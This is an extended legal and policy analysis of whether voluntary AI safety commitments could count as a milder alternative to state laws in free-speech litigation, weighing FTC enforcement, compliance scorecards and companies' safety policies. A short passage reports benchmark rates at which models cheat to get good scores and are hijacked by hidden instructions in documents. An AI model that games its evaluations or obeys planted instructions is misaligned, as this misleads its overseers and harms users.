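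That last promise gets most of the attention, but a breach would be very hard to prove in court. The company chooses the threshold, decides whether its model has reached it and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments may have a say in the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". A company could keep the promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach. The text guards against this somewhat by calling for thresholds that people can assess, but a state would probably have to show that a company crossed its own published threshold and carried on.

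The companies also kept the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve" provided that they tell the public and give reasons. If a company weakens its framework and explains why, it has arguably done what it promised in Seoul.

One paragraph of the Seoul text could matter a lot in a suit involving xAI. Before the text turns to thresholds, the companies affirm a commitment to "current best practices", and the list that follows repeats the eight White House headings almost word for word. xAI never joined the White House commitments, but at Seoul it endorsed red-teaming, the protection of model weights and public reporting. The Seoul promises also cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a developer can't avoid them by saying that its model only equalled a rival's. The weakness for a state is that "best practices" is vaguer than the detailed White House paragraphs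 of 2023.

### Promises that last until regulation

In both White House lists, the companies intend the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In its introduction to the July list, the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Carrier Management (2023) described them as an immediate way to deal with risks ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress.

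Defenders of a mandate can argue from this that the promises were a stopgap. Seven companies agreed to a document that anticipated regulation, so they can hardly cite it as a reason not to regulate. The Seoul text has no such clause, but people who welcomed it expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, speaking as a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

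This would be awkward for xAI's lawyers, but a developer has a good answer. A company can expect regulation without agreeing that any particular regulation is constitutional. Courts ask whether a milder measure would work, and its designers' intentions don't settle that. In *Playboy* the government lost because of an opt-out that Congress had passed alongside the stricter rule and never meant to stand alone.

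The stopgap argument also weakens the claim that the government tried voluntary measures and they failed. If the White House only wanted something to cover the gap before legislation, it wasn't running a serious trial of self-regulation, and poor results would show little about how a scheme designed to last would perform. A state will struggle to argue both that the promises were temporary and that they were a fair test of the voluntary approach.

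The clause also leaves unclear whether the promises are still in force. The companies did not specify whether "regulations" includes state laws such as SB 53, or European ones, or what happens to promises on subjects that a new law leaves out. A developer could claim that its promise to publish safety reports lapsed when SB 53 took effect, so nothing it did in 2026 could breach that promise. In that case the useful evidence would run only from July 2023 to the end of 2025. If a court blocked the law, a developer could also argue that the promises would continue, because no regulation would be in force. But a judge would be right to notice that the companies wrote only that they "intend" the promises to last until regulations take effect.

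### Who did the trying

California, New York and Illinois asked for neither set of promises, so a challenger would say that they can't claim the attempt as their own. The states could reply by citing *McCullen*, where Chief Justice Roberts faulted Massachusetts for ignoring what other places, such as New York City, had done about the same problem. By the same reasoning, California should be able to rely on the federal government's experience. The state would do better to drop the word "tried" and say that it considered the voluntary approach, looked at how it had gone for governments with far more influence over the companies, and decided that its own request would do no better. This argument fits the Third and Fourth Circuits' later reading of *McCullen*, but it requires the legislature to have studied those earlier efforts.

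One problem with the federal attempt is that the government behind it changed. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The voluntary commitments were separate, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. But under the Seoul text, home governments have several jobs, such as advising on thresholds and receiving information too sensitive to publish, and for American companies the home government is the federal government. A developer might argue that the promises suffered because that government stopped attending to them. The state could answer that a safeguard that depends on who won the last election is a poor substitute for a law, but it would need evidence that the change of government made a difference.

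The Trump administration has since obtained promises of its own. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a White House accord that House Speaker Mike Johnson described as voluntary commitments on behalf of the industry. Asked whether it was binding, the president said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Challengers can now argue that a new attempt at voluntary measures has barely begun, while defenders can argue that it repeats one from three years earlier whose result is already known.

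Company safety policies are harder to describe as something a government tried. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, so their policies are the weakest evidence of a government attempt. A signatory that published its first policy afterwards was doing what the British and South Korean governments had asked, so its policy is somewhat closer to a government measure.

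Who asked for the promises may not matter much, because a court could use them in two ways. It may treat them as an alternative, meaning something milder that the state could do instead, and then it matters who asked for them. Or it may treat them as evidence of how much of the problem is left. In *Brown*, Justice Scalia used the video game ratings partly in the second way when he wrote that only a "modest gap" remained for the law to fill. That could be true without any government running the ratings. By the same reasoning, a state could use a broken company policy to show that the danger is still there, whoever wrote the policy. It would then have to explain separately why milder measures of its own would not be enough.

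### Promises given under pressure

A promise counts as a less restrictive measure partly because the company was free to refuse. If the government forced the company to make it, the promise begins to look like a regulation that no legislature passed and no court reviewed.

The leading recent case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. The NRA alleged that she told Lloyd's executives her department would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's then cut its ties with the NRA. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had stated a First Amendment claim, but they were ruling only on allegations, and the Second Circuit dismissed the suit in 2025.

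The Court distinguished persuasion from coercion. Officials may share their views and urge companies to act on them, but they may not do something that people could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. To tell the two apart, courts look at the official's authority, what she communicated and how the company reacted. A company may have been coerced even if it complied without a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission that blacklisted books had no power to impose sanctions, but the Court still found that compliance "was not voluntary".

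The July 2023 announcement has some of these features. The president has enormous authority over the companies, and on the same day the White House promised an executive order and legislation. Carrier Management reported that Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Inflection, said after meeting President Biden that the president had been "very firm and clear". Suleyman added that such competitive companies would not have come together under other circumstances.

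But by that account, Biden was firm that the companies should keep innovating while giving safety a lot of attention, which sounds like persuasion. Nothing in the public record resembles the bargain the NRA alleged, in which an official offered to overlook offences in return for cooperation. Telling an industry that legislation is coming is ordinary politics, and the legislation would presumably have applied to companies whether or not they signed. The purpose also differed, since Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group whose opinions she disliked, whereas the companies mostly agreed to test their products and report the results. The promises about bias come closest to a dispute over viewpoints, and a state could leave them out of its case.

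Even if there was some pressure, the promises would probably still burden speech less than a statute, because a company can reinterpret or drop a promise without paying a fine. It also isn't clear who would want to make the coercion argument in court. A developer that says the promises were working would weaken its case by adding that it made them under duress. The state might find the argument more useful, since it would support Justice Breyer's prediction that an industry slips back once the threat of a law recedes.

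### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

Nonnecke suggested in 2023 that the FTC's existing power over deceptive business practices may be a milder tool than a new law. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the White House announcement, develops this argument. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code. The FTC considers a statement's overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting does not necessarily protect a company. The commentary says the FTC could act at once on the promises about testing and public reporting. It concedes that other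 promises are vague and that judges have seldom tested the theory, because most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements.

No FTC case enforcing a frontier safety promise appears to have become public by mid-October 2026. The agency's earlier work on AI largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. It did warn companies selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", but the examples reported in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* are about customers' data.

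The commission has now begun to look at safety, confirming on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported the next day that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. In mid-October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials, where an investigator would look for claims that turned out to be false. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before under consumer protection law.

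The states' suit bears on the comparison with Massachusetts, which lost *McCullen* partly because it couldn't name one recent prosecution. According to the 2023 commentary, states have "virtually identical" powers against deception. A challenger would say that attorneys general held those powers for more than three years before this group used them against OpenAI, and that states should wait for the outcome of the new cases before adding any restriction on speech. If a court penalised OpenAI for breaking a safety promise, the challenger's argument would become much stronger. If a judge dismissed the claim because the promise was too vague, a state could cite the dismissal as evidence that the less restrictive measure doesn't work, which is the kind of evidence Massachusetts lacked.

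A state could also say that three years is much less than seventeen. Its argument that outsiders can't see most breaches is weaker here, because investigators can subpoena a company's internal documents. A better reply is that a misleading statement must be material to be legally deceptive, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. Material roughly means likely to affect what a consumer does. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework has probably never read the company's promise about insider threats to its model weights, and the people whom a stolen model might harm may not be customers at all.

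The FTC may also have other priorities. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it steered its model's answers away from what users expect without telling them, even to comply with a state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns that companies may find this hard to reconcile with their own responsible-AI commitments. If a developer adjusted its model to reduce bias, in keeping with the seventh White House promise, but didn't tell users, the FTC might treat the adjustment as deceptive. The policy is only a proposal, but a state could reasonably doubt that the FTC will enforce the 2023 promises as they were intended.

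The most serious limit on the FTC route is that a company can openly withdraw a promise. Deception law covers false and misleading claims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by being truthful about what its model is meant to do. A developer that announces it will no longer pause at a certain threshold, and then passes that threshold, has not misled anyone about passing it. Several companies have publicly rewritten their safety policies, as the Seoul text allows.

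A developer could reply that openness is all a disclosure law would achieve. That is a reasonable point against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, at least for the parts that only require a company to publish information. It is much weaker against a law that forbids releasing a dangerous model, because enforcing honesty would not stop the release.

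## What outside scorecards found

The White House commitments have no official monitor, so academics, campaigners and journalists have checked compliance from outside. A state arguing that the promises failed will probably cite their scorecards first, because a percentage is easier to present to a judge than eight loosely worded commitments. But most scorecards measure what companies have published, and a company can keep a promise without publishing anything about it.

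### Sixteen companies, 480 scores

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check. They scored all sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments on 30 indicators, each tied to a passage quoted from the commitments. A company got one point for an indicator if public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and zero otherwise. Four indicators covered the seventh commitment, on social harms, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it protects children.

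The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company then controls its own score. Two of them separately scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 items, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, and they averaged 74.4 per cent. The other ten averaged 40.7. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper gives the average for all sixteen as 52 per cent in one place and 53 in another.

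In the table below, the figures for all sixteen companies are the study's own averages. The Forum column comes from adding up the six members' points in the study's tables.

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 81% |
| Research on social harms | 4 | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% or 53% | 83% |
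| Testing | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Society's great challenges | 3 | 35% | 50% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 44% |

The most striking result was on weight security, where eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, the only Forum member to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three, and only Anthropic described a programme for catching insider threats. The study doesn't show that a thief could copy a frontier model from most of the companies that promised to guard theirs. Such a finding would give a state a powerful argument for a mandate.

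### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document sufficient to prove that a company had met an indicator. They acknowledge this and note that only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company might limit access to its model weights to a dozen people and monitor them all closely, yet score zero because it never described the arrangement. It might also have a good reason not to, since a detailed description of its security could help attackers. The researchers concede this too, but point out that at least one company published something on every weight-security indicator.

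A zero on weight security shows that a company didn't disclose its practices, and a state would need other evidence to show that the company broke its commitment. A zero on public reporting is itself evidence of a broken commitment, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A state could use that finding much more directly than the eleven zeros on weight security.

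Even on reporting, the other side would ask whether the commitments covered the model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024 and acknowledge that the promises may cover other models too. Under the scope clauses, a company that had released nothing stronger since it signed could say it had nothing to report.

A score of one can be as misleading as a zero. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models to watermark. Without the watermarking commitment, the average for the sixteen companies falls to about 46 or 47 per cent. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms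 prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers rewarded any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. A state's lawyer could therefore cite examples to argue that the scores are too generous, and a developer's lawyer could cite others to argue that they are too harsh.

The vague wording of the promises makes this worse. The researchers ask what would count as enough progress on privacy or enough protection for children, and they name ambiguous wording as a main source of their early disagreements. They call 75.6 per cent "substantial agreement", but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so their figure is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. They also refined the criteria in response to their disagreements. That is a normal way to build a rubric, but a hostile lawyer could portray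 it as unfairly changing the standards partway through.

### Figures that don't match

An opposing lawyer would also find mistakes. The abstract gives the companies' average score on weight security as 17 per cent, but the results section gives it as 22.9 per cent. The results section also states that eleven companies score zero and none scores above 66.7 per cent. If so, the average can be no higher than 20.8 per cent, and the 22.9 figure is wrong.

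The error can be traced to the weight-security score of Palantir, a data-analysis company. One set of score tables gives Palantir all three points, which produces exactly 22.9 per cent. Another set gives it zero, which produces 17 per cent, and the text also lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero. The lower figure therefore looks correct.

The same Palantir points cause most of the confusion about the overall average. The tables with the higher Palantir score total 256 points out of 480, or 53.3 per cent, which is the average given in the results section. The company scores listed in the text of that section average 52.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues give 52 per cent in the abstract on the publisher's website and 54 per cent in the conference paper's abstract. None of the printed sets of scores averages 54 per cent.

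The disputed points belong to Palantir, Scale AI and Salesforce. The six Forum members, which matter most to a frontier law, have the same scores in every version. An expert witness could explain the discrepancy in a page, but she would need to do so before she testified, because an opponent could easily attack a paper that contradicts its own abstract.

The scores also depend on how they are averaged. Each indicator counts equally, so the seven questions on public reports carry more than three times the weight of the two on outside reports of flaws. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the overall average to 48 or 49 per cent, raises OpenAI's score to 85 and lowers Anthropic's to 77. The White House text gives no reason to prefer either method.

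### Sending in test reports

In February 2024 a researcher writing in a personal capacity looked up each company's process for reporting flaws in its models and submitted test reports to see whether it worked. The companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to report such flaws. Many had made similar promises to the British government, which also asked them to provide clear and working channels for these reports.

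He marked the companies out of 20. Google and Nvidia scored 20, Google DeepMind (which he marked separately from Google) and Microsoft 18, Inflection 16, Meta 14, Anthropic 13, and Cohere and OpenAI 12. Salesforce scored 9, Adobe and Amazon 6, IBM and Palantir 5, Scale AI 4 and Stability AI 1. A company could have scored 17, enough for a place in the top five, just by listing an email address and answering the messages. He found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies clearly could publish a contact address when they wanted to.

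This evidence is useful because the tester tried to do what the promise was supposed to make possible and recorded what happened, so a company could not improve its mark by publishing promotional material. But he was one person working a few months after the promises began, and his results do not reflect any fixes companies have since made to their inboxes. The method also suits very few of the promises, since an outsider can send a test report but cannot test how well a company guards its weights without trying to steal them.

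His results also differ from those of Wang and colleagues on the same commitment. He gave Nvidia full marks and OpenAI 12 out of 20, while they gave Nvidia zero and OpenAI 100 per cent. Following the White House wording, they asked whether the company offered a bounty or included its AI systems in an existing one. He asked whether a report would reach someone. Nvidia had an exceptionally clear contact point but apparently no bounty that met their test. A judge who saw only one of these scorecards would form the wrong impression of at least one company.

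Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the promises, quotes a third opinion on OpenAI from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety work. He said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, which the commitment was meant to cover. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ran to the end of that year, gave the company both points. OpenAI may have changed its programme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have read it differently.

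Stein-Perlman also said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, and that the wording was loose enough for a bounty with large exclusions to count as compliance. A state could quote him on how weak the companies' efforts were, but it would have to acknowledge that he thought they had mostly kept their promises. His assessment would fit an argument that the promises were too weak to work, but undercut an argument that companies broke them.

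Reporting a flaw seems to have remained difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, the safety non-profit he leads, which tests frontier models for developers before release. He writes that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one organisation's account, though its staff have unusually good access.

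### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The best-known scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, the staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using whatever weights they thought right, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

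One area is the quality of the company's safety framework. The reviewers considered how the company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. The table shows those grades beside the overall ones, with a column for the companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
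| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes (as Zhipu AI) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

The reviewers said that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They also found that four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company honours the Seoul commitments, but it makes up a small part of one area's grade, so the index is not a measure of how well companies keep those commitments.

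Signing at Seoul doesn't appear to track how well a company scored. Signatories hold the top places and the bottom one. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, scored a hundredth of a point apart, and Future of Life Institute staff found no published framework at either. Nine companies are far too few to support a conclusion, but a state could fairly say that the public could learn very little from a signature about what a company would do.

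A developer could question the method on several grounds. The Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody can test whether one harsh reviewer pulled an average down. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by two hundredths of a point. The institute says in a summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

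Two other indicators could cause problems for a state in a free-speech case. The reviewers considered whether each company had endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and how it engaged with policy on AI safety regulation. A developer could point out that the grades in the state's exhibit depend partly on companies' political speech. A careful state would cite the framework grades rather than the overall grades.

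A state could cite the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which says that the widening gap between companies, with no common regulatory floor, highlights "the inadequacy of voluntary pledges". But a court would give less weight to the opinion of a group that favours regulation than to a measurement, and the developer could use the index to argue against a mandate. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now take part, when at first almost none were interested. If publicity changes what companies do, a state could publish such grades itself instead of passing a mandate, much as Illinois could have advertised the game ratings. The state's obvious reply is that the best company still has only a C+ after four rounds of publicity.

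### Transparency scores and tests of the models

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian report, shows that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the index's third edition. The average was 37 in 2023. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

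Some of the 18-point fall in one year must come from harder questions and the addition of less open companies. Between the two editions, the researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and they scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If a state presented the whole fall as a decline in voluntary openness, an expert for the other side could recalculate it using the same companies and the same questions.

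Much of the index also covers things the companies didn't promise, such as disclosing training data and computing power, which the White House commitments don't require. A company can score well on openness and poorly on adherence. IBM had the index's top score, 95, yet Wang and colleagues gave it 53 per cent on the White House commitments, with zero for both testing and weight security.

In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a newer kind of scorecard, which tests the models instead of reviewing company documents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covers 17 benchmarks, including how often a model cheats to get a good score and how often hidden instructions in a document can hijack it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, against 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other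 Google models resisted hijacking best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in under 3 per cent of cases, while a model from Nvidia failed 94.3 per cent of the time.

No company promised a particular rate of cheating or hijacking, so these results can't show that anyone broke a commitment. They could still help a state show that a danger remains, because a 94.3 per cent failure rate at a company that signed the White House commitments is evidence of some danger even if the company kept every promise. A challenger would say that the figures show some developers doing very well without a legal duty, and that Gray Swan's co-founder hopes publishing them will start a "race to the top".

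### Why 74.4 per cent is not 80 per cent

In *Brown*, the Supreme Court was satisfied with a voluntary scheme under which shops refused about 80 per cent of under-17s who tried to buy M-rated games. The six Forum members scored 74.4 per cent on their promises. Someone, probably a developer's lawyer, will compare the two figures and argue that the frontier companies did nearly as well as the scheme the Court accepted when it struck down California's law.

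The FTC got its number by sending teenagers into shops to try to buy. Each attempt tested what California wanted to prevent, a sale to a minor, and the person recording the result didn't work for the shop. The 20 per cent of attempts that ended in a sale were actual failures of the scheme.

The Forum figure comes from 180 scores, 30 for each of six companies. They earned 134 points and missed 46. Eight of the misses were on public reporting, where not publishing breaks the promise. The other 38 were on matters the companies never promised to publish, such as testing practices and weight security. Their adherence would be 172 out of 180, or about 96 per cent, if they had done all 38 of those things privately, and 74.4 per cent if they had done none. Nobody outside the companies knows where in that range the true figure is. Some of the 134 points may also be too generous, such as Anthropic's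 four for watermarking audio and images, which it doesn't generate.

The comparison is nearly fair only for public reporting, where the six companies earned 34 of 42 points, or 81 per cent, almost exactly the rate at which shops refused to sell games to teenagers. This helps the developer more than the overall figure does. But the units still differ, because one sale of a game is much like the next, while a safety evaluation is one of a handful of disclosures about a product that hundreds of millions of people may use. The score counts a missing evaluation the same as a missing paragraph about suitable uses, which makes little sense if the purpose is to prevent disasters.

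A state would do better to put the eight misses in evidence individually than to cite the percentages. Amazon and Google each lacked a public report on adversarial testing, and Meta lacked that and a report on social risks. Microsoft lacked reports on safety evaluations and social risks. OpenAI lacked reports on its model's limitations and appropriate uses, which is surprising for a company that publishes long system cards. The researchers released their justification for every score, so the state's staff could check each miss, drop any that didn't hold up and ask the companies about the rest.

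### How a scorecard reaches a judge

At trial, a study is normally introduced through an expert witness. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls the expert must show that her opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether other scholars have reviewed the method, how often it goes wrong and whether people in the field accept it. The study by Wang and colleagues would probably meet this standard, since it was published at a peer-reviewed conference and its sources and scores were released. Its clerical errors and the meaning of a zero would then affect how much weight the judge gave it. The Future of Life Institute's grades would be harder to admit, because an expert can't easily explain an average of seven confidential judgments. The researcher who sent the test reports might not need to be an expert,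 since he could testify about what he sent and who replied.

Many of these cases never reach trial. Companies usually ask for a preliminary injunction to block a law before then, and judges deciding these requests work mostly from written declarations and apply the rules of evidence loosely. A state could attach a scorecard to an official's declaration, and the other side might get no chance to question the people who compiled it. An appeals court could then rely on a 52 per cent average that nobody had examined closely. A developer could attach its own favourable figures just as easily.

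The other route is through the legislature. Lawmakers can read a study, hear from its authors and cite it in a bill's findings without meeting any evidence rule. How much courts defer to those findings depends on the level of scrutiny. Wang and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and published it in October. California enacted SB 53 between those dates, so its legislators could have used the early version. The scores describe companies as they stood at the end of 2024, though, so a judge hearing a case in 2027 would want to know what had happened since.

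### What would have happened without the promises

None of these scorecards shows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap, and they want companies to report on each commitment partly to show whether making it changed their behaviour.

The promises probably had little to do with some of the good scores. Every company got the point for reporting its model's capabilities, and the researchers put that down to market forces, since a developer wants customers to know what its product can do. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 for the eight that signed in September. The earlier start probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the July companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House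 had invited the companies closest to the frontier, which had the most safety staff to begin with.

Someone could make a rough comparison by scoring documents from June 2023, the month before the first commitments, on the same 30 questions to see which points the companies had already earned. They could also score developers that never accepted the White House commitments, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and check whether the signatories improved faster. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that sign differ from companies that don't, and because archived web pages are incomplete, but it would be better than a single snapshot taken after the commitments were made.

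A developer can't use these studies to prove that the promises were working, since high scores might reflect what the companies would have done anyway, but it doesn't have to prove that. A state doesn't strictly need to know what the promises changed, because it can argue that too much danger remained whatever their effect. It does need to compare how companies behave under promises with how they behave under a law. Someone could make that comparison by scoring the first full year of company reports under SB 53 on the same questions that Wang and colleagues asked.

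## Promises kept, missed and rewritten

The scorecards give only a snapshot, but the companies' own documents are dated, and in some of them a company explains why it acted when it did. By the end of June 2026, the leading American developers had published most of what they had promised, though several were late. Anthropic had also withdrawn its pledge to stop if it couldn't make a model safe, perhaps the most demanding promise in the field, before it ever had to stop.

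### Who published a safety policy

The easiest promise to check is the one made at Seoul, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an index of these documents kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In December 2025 it covered the sixteen original signatories and four companies that had joined since. Twelve of the twenty had published a policy. Ten were original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI), and two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later.

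Six companies had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu from the original list, and 01.AI and Minimax from the later signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR lists neither among the published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already listed twelve policies in March 2025, so the total did not rise for the rest of the year.

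Ten out of sixteen is well below the rate at which shops turned minors away in *Brown*. A challenger would point to the dates instead. Three of the ten companies had policies before Seoul, and Naver published one within weeks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just ahead of the summit, and xAI posted a draft. The fact that so many companies finished so close together is good evidence that a promise with a deadline got them to write something, and it is better evidence of cause than any of the scorecards.

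Publishing a policy does not show that the policy is good, and METR warns that listing one does not mean endorsing it. Few of the missing companies build models near the frontier, so their absence matters less than their number suggests. All five American developers that the Future of Life Institute grades had a final policy by the end of August 2025.

### Safeguards that companies put in place

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a promise changing what a company did. Its policy required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company also had to apply these safeguards if it couldn't show that a model fell short of that threshold. It couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards when it released the model in May 2025.

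Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it developed more accurate classifiers "in order to comply with our ASL-3 deployment standard". Classifiers are programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. This statement links a particular safeguard to a particular promise, as Wang and colleagues wanted companies to do. But it is the company's own account, and an expert for the state would ask to see the internal records.

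According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the model. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who could get access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

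That reasoning is plausible, since a developer who discovers that a rule addresses the wrong threat should change it. But a company that relaxes a standard a week before the deadline can't expect a judge to treat its compliance as strong proof that the promise was binding.

OpenAI has also applied its own rules cautiously when it was unsure of a model's capabilities. Its policy requires safeguards before it releases any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It did the same for cyberattack with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models this way "out of an abundance of caution" when the company could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold.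 Each decision meant extra work and restrictions on a product OpenAI wanted to sell.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, disputed the second decision. OpenAI's rules call for a report on safeguards against misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) if a model is High in any tracked field. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without meeting that requirement. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives this reading some support, because the sentence appears in a table row about long-range autonomy. Anyone trying to prove a breach of other commitments would face the same difficulty, because the company that writes a rule also interprets it.

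Government testing also began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. These agreements are among the developers' best evidence because a government agency was a party to them, but a company may decline to renew them.

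### Late and missing documents

xAI posted its draft policy in time for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said that it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the final policy in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. It doesn't appear to have explained the delay. In July it had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published nothing on the results until the card appeared in August.

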